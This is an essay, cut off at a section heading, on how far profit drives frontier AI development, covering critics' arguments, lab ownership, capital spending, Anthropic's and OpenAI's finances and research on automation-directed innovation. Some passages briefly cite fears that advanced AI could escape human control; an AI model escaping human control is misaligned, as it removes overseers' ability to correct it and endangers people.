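# How far the profit motive drives the development of AI

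## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable in the world. These models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Compute is expensive, so frontier labs need a great deal of money from others, most of whom expect to make a profit.

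Many critics blame the profit motive for how fast AI is becoming more capable and how few rules govern it. They argue that the owners of AI companies expect the technology to bring them wealth and control, and that this expectation determines how quickly the companies build it, what they build and how careful they are. Others reply that scientific ambition or rivalry between states would drive AI development even without the profit motive. The two sides are often arguing about different claims.

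### The critics

The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the case at length in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. Several leading AI scientists fear that advanced AI could escape human control and even wipe out humanity. The heads of the top labs signed a public statement of that fear but kept building. Lovely's explanation is largely economic. Lovely argues that companies seeking profit will press on, "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear", because the gains from a more powerful model go to the company while everybody shares the danger. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality.

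Lovely's figures give a sense of the pull. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft's own market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A share price has many causes, so not all of that trillion was a reward for AI, but other companies could hardly miss it. Care attracted far fewer people. One estimate from September 2022 found about four hundred full-time AI safety researchers in the world, while a single AI conference in 2021 had drawn nearly thirty thousand researchers. (That is a loose comparison, since most people at such a conference don't work on frontier models.)

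Two years later, Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) described the labs' goal as a machine that "produces labor itself", and the whole project as a way to turn capital into other people's unemployment, "all to maximize value for shareholders". The labs are fairly open about the first part. They say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and OpenAI defines it as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

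Lovely's most testable claim appears in the newsletter Obsolete, in a post about the book. Lovely expects unregulated competitors to do "whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. This is a more careful prediction than "companies ignore safety". It implies that companies will fix a chatbot that insults customers, because it loses them money, but will stop working on alignment when more of it no longer helps them compete.

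In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick argues that extraordinary investment in AI requires extraordinary returns, and that only products that replace workers can deliver them, because an employer will pay less for a tool that assists an employee than for one that removes a salary. Butterick represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies, so he is not neutral, but his argument about what employers will pay can be judged separately from his interests.

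The best-known version of the complaint comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Chiang asked listeners to imagine that the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. Chiang thought people would then worry much less about a new technology, because most of what they fear is that corporations will use it to cut costs by laying them off.

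Chiang's thought experiment is a good one, but it changes what happens to people who lose their jobs, not the profit motive. Denmark has private companies and shareholders, and they seek profit too. The comparison also covers only some of the fears, since a generous welfare state would do little for anybody if an AI system escaped human control. Around the same time, Chiang published an essay arguing that AI will probably never improve itself far beyond human ability, a scenario close to the danger that worries Lovely most.

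### What the owners own

A shareholder owns part of a company. Each share entitles its holder to part of whatever the company pays out to its owners, and usually to a vote on matters such as who sits on the board of directors. A young company typically sells shares privately, in funding rounds, to a few large investors. Later it may hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale to the general public, after which anyone can buy and sell the shares on a stock exchange. Companies do this to raise money, and it also gives early investors and employees a market for their shares.

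Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026), which implies about 18 billion shares. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that buyers had taken 1.127 billion of them, so they paid around $93.5 billion for some 6% of the company. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion worth, and the rest of the money, before fees, went to Anthropic.

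The $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic applies the price of the most recently sold shares to the whole company, so nobody has actually paid that amount. The share price reflects what buyers think the company will earn. Six months earlier, investors in a private round had paid $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Owners can thus grow very rich on expectations years before a company makes a profit, even if it never does. A profit incentive here therefore means the financial gain a company or its owners can expect from an action, including a rise in the share price as well as accounting profit.

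The three best-known labs started out independent, each putting its mission ahead of money, and their ownership has since diverged. According to Lovely, at the start of 2024 Google owned DeepMind outright, Microsoft had bought 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm for $13 billion, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon combined. OpenAI's for-profit arm answered to the board of a nonprofit, which had no shareholders. These figures are old, and Anthropic's listing alone has made part of this account out of date.

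The people with a claim on a company's profits can also be different from the people who control its votes. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to prospective buyers of its shares, shows that seven founders together hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust elects most of the directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter obliges directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. "The owners" of an AI company can therefore mean people with a claim on the profits, people with the votes, or both. Here the term covers all of them, whether they are founders, investors or parent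 companies.

### Three claims under one name

The weakest version of the critics' claim is that profit speeds AI up. Expected gains attract investment, which pays for compute and researchers, so more capable models arrive sooner than they otherwise would. Hardly anyone disputes this. Lovely reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen believes slowing AI down "will cost lives", and for someone with that view the speed is a point in favour of profit. To make the claim a criticism, critics have to explain why faster is worse, and they usually say that safety research and law can't keep up.

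A stronger version holds that profit also decides what companies build and how carefully they build it. This requires a gap between the most profitable AI and the AI that people would choose if they took every harm and expense into account. Lovely plainly believes the gap exists, calling deep learning, the technique behind current AI, incredible in the newsletter post on *Obsolete* but complaining that it is aimed at "the wrong things by the wrong people for the wrong reasons". Evidence on this version can come from inside the industry, such as which products get funding and what happens to a safety measure once it starts to cost money.

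The strongest version of the claim is that profit is the main cause, and that other owners with the same chips and researchers would have acted very differently. This is much harder to check because it concerns a world that doesn't exist. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without any shareholders, and the Chinese state has its own reasons to back AI, so removing profit doesn't guarantee restraint. But the leading labs are companies, which counts in the claim's favor. In an interview that Lovely quotes, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "a real weird thing that this is not a government project".

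Testing whether profit is the main cause by imagining its removal can mislead if profit and national rivalry are each strong enough to drive AI forward alone. If profit were removed, governments would supply the money and the outcome would barely change. Profit would then fail the test, even though it had been driving development until then. A historian might reasonably attribute AI's development to profit in that situation, but a legislator who hoped to slow AI by restricting profit would be disappointed.

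Lovely titled the economic section of the 2024 article "Capitalism Makes It Worse". This is a claim about the direction of AI development and the care taken in it, and it leaves room for other causes. He mentions that some people may be after "the glory of creating digital superintelligence" instead of riches, and the book treats rivalry between countries as a separate problem. Chiang uses the strongest language, attributing job losses to capitalism and denying that they are intrinsic to the technology. I don't think either has shown that other owners would have built something very different.

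### Motive and incentive

Whether the labs' founders are motivated by money matters less than one would think. Defenders of the labs often point out that the founders don't seem to be, and that may well be true.

A motive is what a person wants, while an incentive is what a person or company stands to gain from an action, whether or not anyone there cares about the gain. One developer at a leading lab told Lovely in 2023 that the leaders typically believe AI will make money unnecessary, so seeking profit is "largely instrumental" for them, a way to raise funds. The developer added that the investors then press for profit. This is one anonymous person's account, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their testimony.

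Suppose two labs start out equal and neither cares about money. One releases products quickly and shows investors rising income, while the other holds its models back for another year of testing. The next generation of models costs several times as much to train, and investors put their money in the first lab. The second can't afford the next round of training, its best researchers leave for a place with more compute, and after a few years it is no longer a frontier lab. The labs that remain at the frontier behave as if they sought profit, even if no one in them became greedy, because the labs that behaved otherwise dropped out.

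This pressure can be strong, judging by figures in Lovely's article. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of AI safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft has since invested more than 400 times as much as Open Philanthropy gave. A lab that relied on donations would have needed donors who could give far more to stay at the frontier.

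Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and was then advising Elon Musk's AI company xAI, concluded that intentions don't particularly matter under such intense competition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told Klein in 2021 that the company's founders had been nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit", and that nobody should want such an incentive attached to very powerful AI.

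Still, the argument from dropping out proves less than Hendrycks claims. It works only where money is scarce and the people who provide it care mainly about returns. A lab has some slack if it has a rich, patient parent company or founders who can't be outvoted. Anthropic's special share looks like an attempt to create this slack, but founders who can outvote the shareholders still can't make anyone buy shares the next time the company needs money. The argument also assumes that caution costs a lab funding. If customers or investors come to prefer careful companies, the same process will eliminate the careless ones.

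The remedy depends on whether the problem is bad motives or the profit incentive. Better people in charge would fix bad motives, but if the incentive is the problem, new executives would soon do much the same things as the old ones. The remedy would then have to change what is profitable, for example through taxes, liability for harm, or rules that bind every competitor.

### The argument in six steps

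None of the critics sets the whole argument out in order. Assembled from their various versions, it goes like this:

1. Owners and investors expect very large returns from AI, and therefore put in sums that no other backer would match.
2. Those expected returns decide what companies build. Effort goes to whatever customers and investors will pay most for, above all systems that can take over a worker's job, and other useful kinds of AI get less.
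3. The company that gets there first expects an outsized share of the gains. Each company therefore races, which means that it develops faster, and tests less, than it would choose to if its rivals weren't also developing.
4. Companies escape much of the harm they cause. Where the cost of an accident or a lost job falls on other people, a risk can pay for the company and still be a bad one for everybody together.
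5. When a company's stated mission conflicts with returns, investors prevail, because the company needs their money and its own staff often hold shares.
6. Companies and their owners use some of their money and influence to keep the rules weak, so that the law doesn't correct what the market gets wrong.

A critic doesn't need all six steps for every claim. Large expected returns are enough to support the claim that profit speeds up AI development. The claim that profit also affects what gets built, and how carefully, depends on how companies choose products, whether they rush, and whether they avoid paying for the harms they cause. The problem is more serious if neither a company's mission nor the law can correct it. Even all six steps together don't show that profit is the main cause, because they don't establish what researchers, governments and armed forces would have done in the companies'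 place.

A critic whose argument needs all six steps can be fairly sure of each one without being justified in feeling sure of the whole argument. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. The real figure would probably be higher, because the steps aren't independent. For example, a company that has raised a fortune on expected returns has both more reason to hurry and more money to spend on lobbying.

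## What investors put in and what they expect back

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to the running tally in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The total is nearly three times what it was two years ago, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). The Planetary Society estimates that the whole Apollo programme cost about $257 billion in 2020 dollars over more than a decade. The four companies spent $210 billion between July and September.

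Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and cloud data centres run many ordinary websites and databases. But the same four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, some of it already on AI, and an increase of nearly $500 billion in two years is hard to explain by anything other than AI.

Promises to spend in later years are even larger. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of them at five companies, the same four plus Oracle (Stanciuc, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, 2026). The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), breaks this down into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's is over $800 billion, nearly half of it for data centre leases that haven't started and can run for 30 years. The totals include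 some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Meta's consumer gadgets. Although Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, the building boom has pushed both into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeds the cash their operations bring in.

Only companies spend this much on AI, and that has changed who trains the models. Universities released most of the significant machine learning models until 2014. In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable ones, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, and governments produced very few. "Notable" is a broad category, and all the models now competing to be the best come from companies.

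### What the two biggest independent labs earn and owe

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from the big technology companies, so the labs' bills are largely those companies' sales. Their results for the third quarter of 2026 look like this:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
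| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Future spending | $895 billion, committed | $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, projected for 2026–2030 |

Anthropic's revenue, loss and commitments come from its own filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks of what it tells investors. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the revenue and valuation, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the loss. The two labs have historically counted revenue differently, so the first row is only a rough comparison.

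An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. Anthropic's was small, and the company had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Its net loss, which includes financial items, was $23.3 billion, and for the first half of the year it was $80 billion. Most of this was a paper loss that arose because investors valued Anthropic more highly. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss for the company.

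OpenAI's losses are more ordinary. It took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The company doesn't expect to break even soon. In a July 2026 presentation, it projected that its revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that it would burn $278 billion of cash along the way (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The projected cost of compute and infrastructure is far larger than the cash burn because revenue covers part of that cost and OpenAI's partners finance much of the building.

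That forecast already looks a little shaky. OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current sales pace projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Results for the quarter were nearly 20% below the company's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

### Where the return could come from

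Chatbot subscriptions won't pay for all this. At $20 a month, a common price, it would take about 800 million paying subscribers to bring in $195 billion a year, and serving them would cost a good deal. (The reason for choosing $195 billion will be clear in a moment.)

Wages are a much bigger target, because they are the largest cost in the world economy. The International Labour Organization put labour's share of world output at 52.4% in 2024. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so people earn roughly $60 trillion a year by working. An ordinary software company competes for its customers' software budgets, while a company whose product does paid work competes for their payrolls, in almost any industry, without having to pick one in advance. OpenAI's $350 billion forecast for 2030 is far above its present revenue but equals about 0.6% of what the world's workers earn.

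How much would AI have to earn to repay the spending? Take the top of the range for 2026, $740 billion, and suppose that the four companies want the money back over five years with a 10% annual return. This is the same sum a bank does for a loan with equal yearly payments:

annual payment = 740 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $195 billion

That is only about a third of one percent of world labour income, but it has to be left over after the companies have paid for electricity, staff and the other costs of running the data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate, before costs. The two labs don't have to cover the whole amount, because the cloud companies have other AI customers, and Meta and Alphabet can earn some of their money back through better advertising. Even so, today's AI revenue alone does not justify the spending.

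The annual payment depends a lot on how long the equipment stays useful. Chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, as Tully (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and chips go out of date quickly. The payment rises to almost $300 billion a year if the money has to come back in three years, and falls to $120 billion if it can come back over ten.

A more serious complication is that 2026 is only one year. If the companies spent $740 billion every year, by the fifth year they would be paying off five years' worth of equipment at once and would need about $975 billion annually. Suppose also that half of AI revenue goes on running costs, and that customers, who need a reason to switch, pay a third of the wages they save. AI would then have to do work for which people now earn nearly $6 trillion, about a tenth of all labour income. These last two assumptions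 are guesses, and some AI revenue will come from new products that replace nobody's wages. But the exercise shows how widely the plausible answers range, from a negligible share of the world's wages to one of the largest economic changes in history.

So far, revenue comes mainly from businesses. Companies paying by use supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). They use its models for tasks such as programming and accounting. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers spending over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. That growth is evidence that employers will pay for machine work, whether it replaces staff or helps them.

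### Bills that arrive whether or not customers do

A long contract for compute makes it more expensive for a lab to slow down. Tully looked at seven of Anthropic's infrastructure deals, worth a total of $630 billion. By value, 70% of them are non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay about $441 billion even if it leaves the machines idle. Its customers have made few such commitments, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver.

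Anthropic told prospective shareholders that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. In the same document, it warned them that it expects its growth rate to decline.

If the $441 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $120 million a day. The real schedule is surely less even. At that rate, it would owe about $11 billion while it held back a new model for three months of extra testing. It could still earn money from older models during that time, so the whole $11 billion wouldn't be wasted. But a lab with fixed contracts can't reduce its compute bill while it waits, as it could if it rented compute by the month.

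Labs that intend to keep growing sign these long contracts because they make compute cheaper. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs it significantly more than compute under multi-year deals. But a lab that has signed a long contract would save much less by later deciding not to keep growing.

A lab could grow by finding more customers for its existing models, but the prices it can charge for them fall. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has been cutting its prices aggressively. When several companies offer models of the same ability, each has to charge less, and the most obvious way to keep charging more is to offer a better model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure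 for developing future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving its customers.

The pressure is easy to exaggerate, though. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale later brought in more than $80 billion. In the ten-year example, that would cover the non-cancellable bills for more than five years. A lab with that much money can afford a three-month delay. OpenAI has less room for delay. It lost more in the third quarter than it took in, and it depends on investors continuing to believe in its growth.

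Some of those investors are also suppliers, so they can earn a return in two ways. Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic, which has pledged at least $389.9 billion to four suppliers: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Amazon gains if Anthropic's shares rise, and also when Anthropic pays it for compute. Anthropic doesn't have to make a profit to pay for compute, as long as it can find the money. But if Anthropic and its rivals could no longer pay, the suppliers would have many underused data centres, and their shares in the labs would lose value at the same time.

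### Can a company that loses money be seeking profit?

OpenAI lost around $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited documents cited in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). A loss that large might lead readers to doubt that the company is run for profit.

But investors pay for what they expect a company to earn later. An investor who wants 10% a year from a company worth $1.5 trillion needs $150 billion a year in dividends and rising share value. Anthropic's total revenue, at its third-quarter pace, is $68 billion a year. The people who bought its shares in November knew this from the prospectus. The sale was the largest stock market debut ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

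Much of the loss is also a choice. A lab that stopped training new models would immediately save most of its research spending and might look very profitable for a year or two. Labs keep training because their customers would otherwise soon move to a competitor's better model. A factory owner who spends heavily on a new production line is in a similar position, except that accounting rules spread the cost of the line over many years but count most research spending immediately.

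Losses are weak evidence of anyone's motives. A lab would lose money if its leaders wanted to get rich later, but also if they wanted to build AGI with other people's money and didn't mind whether the investors ever got it back. The investors' motives are easier to infer. Some may enjoy being close to history, but pension funds that pay $83 a share generally expect a financial return.

The critics' argument also doesn't depend on the investors being right. Even if the boom turns out to be a bubble, the expectation of profit will still have led investors to fund the data centres and the models, and so contributed to any harm the models did.

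### Does profit call forth too little innovation?

The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to the companies that introduce it. He compared falling production costs in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 with the profits companies earned beyond an ordinary return on their capital. Innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gain. They captured around 7% at first, but competitors copied them and the extra profit shrank by about a fifth each year. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

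If AI follows the same pattern, its owners will receive a few cents of every dollar of benefit. Some projects worth doing for society won't be profitable for a company, so the profit incentive will produce too little AI, too slowly. On this view, the $740 billion is, if anything, too small.

Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate is a good reply to anyone who thinks that large private investment must be excessive because it is large. It doesn't answer the critics, because it compares what innovators gain with what their customers gain and leaves out externalities. Leaded petrol would look fine by that measure, since drivers got better engines and the manufacturers kept only part of the benefit, but other people breathed in the lead. Suppose a new AI model creates $100 of value for its users, its developer keeps $2, and it imposes an expected $150 of harm on everyone else. The developer still has a reason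 to build it, even though it leaves the world worse off. The harms of AI may not be anything like that large, but the estimate doesn't measure them.

The figure is also an average over half a century of every kind of improvement, and today's investors are betting that AI will be an exception. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The market now values the company at over a trillion dollars more than investors have put in. That difference is roughly the extra profit they expect, the kind Nordhaus found to be small and short-lived. If his pattern holds for AI, many of these investors will be disappointed and customers will get a bargain. If it doesn't, the owners will keep an unusually large part of the gains, which is closer to what the critics fear.

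### Compute as private property

Companies own most of the advanced chips, even though governments are richer. One reply to Lovely's 2024 article attributes this to incentives. AI progress depends on accumulating computing equipment, and capitalism is, almost by definition, a system in which people can own productive equipment and keep the income from it. Anyone who expects chips to earn more than they cost has a reason to keep buying them, and doesn't have to persuade a parliament first. A central planner could in theory put 20% of national income into compute, but the officials involved would gain no more from it than any other citizen, so they would have little personal reason to push for it.

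The person who made this argument mostly counts it in capitalism's favour, because he expects faster AI to be good. He grants that someone who thinks rapid progress is dangerous can use the same argument to call for restraints on private ownership.

The argument fits the evidence on who trains the leading models, but ownership alone does not explain the spending. Companies owned computers for decades without spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. They began buying compute on this scale only when they expected very large income from it, which ownership let them keep. They should therefore stop buying if they stop expecting that income, whereas a government pursuing AI for military reasons might continue.

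This makes the claim about profit testable. If expected returns fell sharply and spending continued, something other than profit would have to be driving it. There hasn't been a good opportunity to test this. OpenAI's sales have been flat for only two months, and contracts already signed would keep much of the spending going for years after investors lost confidence. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

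## Whether profit steers AI towards replacing workers

Butterick thinks that AI can repay its investors only by replacing workers. Economists have studied similar claims about older industries for decades, and they have good evidence that profit influences what inventors work on. It is less clear that most of the profit comes from replacing people, since that depends on wages, taxes, competition and how much more of a product customers want.

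### How rewards direct invention

In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when labour or a material becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. The modern form of this idea is directed technical change, the theory that inventors work on whatever kind of technology pays best. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, sets out a version in which scientists choose between two kinds of technology. These could be machines that replace workers and machines that workers use. A scientist who invents a new machine earns a profit on every one sold:

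reward = μ × ψ × x

Here ψ is the cost of making one machine, μ is the markup as a fraction of that cost, and x is the number of machines sold. If a machine costs $1,000 to make and sells for $1,200, the markup is 0.2, and the inventor earns $1 million by selling 5,000 machines.

Sales of a machine rise with the price of what it helps to produce. When shirts become more expensive, clothing makers buy more sewing machines. Sales also rise with the size of the market, so a machine for ten million tailors has ten times the potential sales of one for a million. Wages have much the same effect on sales of a machine that replaces workers, because employers will pay more for a substitute when workers cost more. The markup is the inventor's share of the gain. Competition from imitators lowers it, so an invention that anyone can copy earns little even if it is very useful.

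Scientists move to the kind of technology with the higher reward. As they improve it, its products become cheaper and the next improvement earns less, so some of them eventually return to the other kind. But each advance in a field makes the next one easier, an effect known as path dependence. If this effect is strong enough, research concentrates in one kind of technology and the other stops advancing, perhaps only because the first had an early lead.

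The market can still get the mixture right. To see when it doesn't, Acemoglu compares the scientists' choices with those of a planner who counts everybody's gains and losses. Let the ratio be the amount of technology 2 in use for each unit of technology 1. If both have the same markup, then:

planner's ratio ÷ market's ratio = [(1 − τ₂) ÷ (1 − τ₁)]^(σ ÷ (1 − δσ))

In this formula, τ is the harm a technology does to outsiders, as a share of what an improvement in it adds to output. σ measures how easily the economy can switch between the workers who go with each technology, and δ measures the strength of path dependence. Suppose that improving machines that replace workers (technology 2) does outside harm equal to a fifth of what it adds to output, that improving the other technology does none, and that σ is 2. Without path dependence, the exponent is 2 and the planner would want 64% of the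 market's ratio. With a δ of 0.25, the exponent is 4 and the planner would want only 41%. The numbers are made up, but the example shows how a fairly modest harm can lead to a large error in what people invent.

### Medicines and machines

The theory is hard to test because a good invention creates a large market for itself, so a link between sales and invention doesn't prove that the sales came first. In 2004, Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* by using the American baby boom. People of different ages take different medicines, and the number of fifty-year-olds in any year depends on births half a century earlier, which drug companies can't influence. Acemoglu and Linn worked out the typical age of the users of each category of drug, calculated how its potential market changed as the baby boomers aged, and compared this with the new drugs that the US regulator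 approved.

As the market for young people's medicines shrank, fewer new ones appeared, while more appeared for middle-aged people. A 1% larger potential market led to 4% more new non-generic drugs and 4% to 6% more drugs with a new active ingredient. Actual spending also rose by around 4% for each 1% rise in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in line with sales.

The later paper *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and methods and found a much weaker response. It estimated that the number of new drugs rises by 0.23% when the expected market grows by 1%. On that estimate, doubling the market brings only about 17% more drugs, and each additional drug requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue. Both studies found that larger markets lead to more new drugs, but their estimates of the effect differ by a factor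 of about four.

In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) studied machines that do people's work, which are closer to AI. Makers of industrial machinery sell to factories in many countries, and the wages those factories pay affect what the makers can sell. The researchers followed 3,236 machinery makers from 1997 to 2011, using each firm's earlier patents to estimate where its customers were, and combined this with wages in 41 countries. When the customers' low-skilled workers became 1% more expensive, the firms applied for 2% to 5% more automation patents about two years later. Their patents on other machinery improvements showed no such response.

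Germany's Hartz reforms, passed between 2003 and 2005, provided a second test. They brought more people into the labour market and made low-skilled labour cheaper. Foreign machinery firms that relied more on German customers then produced fewer automation inventions than firms that relied on them less, so the reforms changed what inventors in other countries worked on.

The 2% to 5% estimate doesn't apply directly to AI, however. When *highly* skilled workers became more expensive, automation patents fell by a similar amount, presumably because it takes skilled people to install and run the machines. AI companies now sell to employers of highly skilled workers such as programmers and accountants. *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a University of Zurich press release about the study, reports that the researchers want further work on how rising high-skill wages affect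 technologies such as AI. High salaries probably do draw AI developers towards automating these jobs, since a language model can take over tasks that a factory robot could not.

### Which inventions make workers more valuable

Splitting technology into "replaces workers" and "helps workers" is too crude, because a tool can help a worker do more and still lower their pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, divide new technologies into five kinds according to what happens to the value of human expertise:

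| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Can rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Can rise or fall |
| Automation | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A fingertip oxygen sensor that lets a medical technician do what once took a lab | Rises for newcomers, may fall for established experts |
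| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises |

The first two may or may not help workers, because faster work makes the product cheaper. If electricians can wire a house in half the time and customers don't want much more wiring, the price may fall so far that electricians earn less. Only the creation of new tasks is clearly good for workers, and Acemoglu and colleagues reserve the term "pro-worker" for technologies that make human skills more valuable.

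Skills have to be scarce as well as useful to command high pay. Air traffic controllers earn around $145,000 a year in the United States and school crossing guards about $40,000, although both prevent collisions. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days. An AI tool that let anybody direct aircraft safely after three days of training would be very useful, but it would cut controllers' pay even if they all kept their jobs.

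The same underlying AI can be used to build very different tools. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained helper step by step through work that used to need a certified mechanic. Another helps a trained mechanic diagnose rare faults and does the paperwork. A third teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no experts to displace. An airline could want any of them. The first would save it the most on wages, but the second might keep more planes in the air.

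Companies seeking profit have created plenty of new work. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had a kind of job that didn't exist in 1940. Labour's share of income rose over the first eighty years of the twentieth century and then fell. It fell most in American manufacturing, from 74% of value added in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Owners wanted profit just as much in 1950 as in 2000, so the desire for profit can't by itself explain the change. The kinds of inventions that were profitable must have changed.

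### Why companies might neglect them

Acemoglu and colleagues believe the market now invests too little in pro-worker AI. They admit that such tools are "arguably pro-firm", and the underinvestment does seem odd, since employers should want tools that make their staff more productive. They offer several explanations.

An employer can gain from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in a job that depends on special knowledge of the firm's product, and could earn $20 elsewhere. A machine does the same work for $25. The employer saves $5 an hour by switching, but the worker loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off. Economists call the extra $10 in the worker's original wage a rent, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at jobs with high rents. A firm in conflict with a trade union has a similar reason to prefer machines,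 because they make it less dependent on union members.

The US tax system adds to this by taxing employment much more heavily than investment in software or equipment that automates work. If a person would do a job for $100 and software would do it for $105, a $10 tax on employment alone makes the software cheaper for the employer, even though it costs more before tax. Taxing both equally would remove that bias and still leave employers free to automate.

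Developers are subject to path dependence because the leading AI companies have already built up staff, products and sales teams around automation software for businesses. Start-ups build on these companies' models and often hope to be bought by one of them, so they tend to make products that fit those companies' existing business. A tool that takes years to develop, and that workers must first learn to use, is a less attractive investment than an automation product that is ready to sell.

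Ideology also pushes AI towards replacing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI researchers have always seen machines that match or exceed people at everything as the field's highest goal. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years also has little reason to build a better tool for electricians, because AGI would soon make the tool obsolete.

Critics of the profit motive can use the first three explanations, but ideology fits their argument less well. High rents and lopsided taxes make replacing workers more profitable than it should be, and path dependence keeps companies selling what already sells. But if a company could earn more from tools for electricians and pursues AGI anyway, it is giving up profit for an idea. Investors who share that idea will still expect AGI to be the better investment, so it may be impossible for outsiders to tell whether profit or ideology is driving the decision.

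The evidence for the basic claim of underinvestment is also thin. Acemoglu and colleagues say that there are no authoritative estimates of what share of AI effort goes into automation, and that their own assessment is partly based on anecdotes. They have shown why a market could neglect pro-worker AI, but have not established how much the AI market neglects it.

### Twenty firms and their customers

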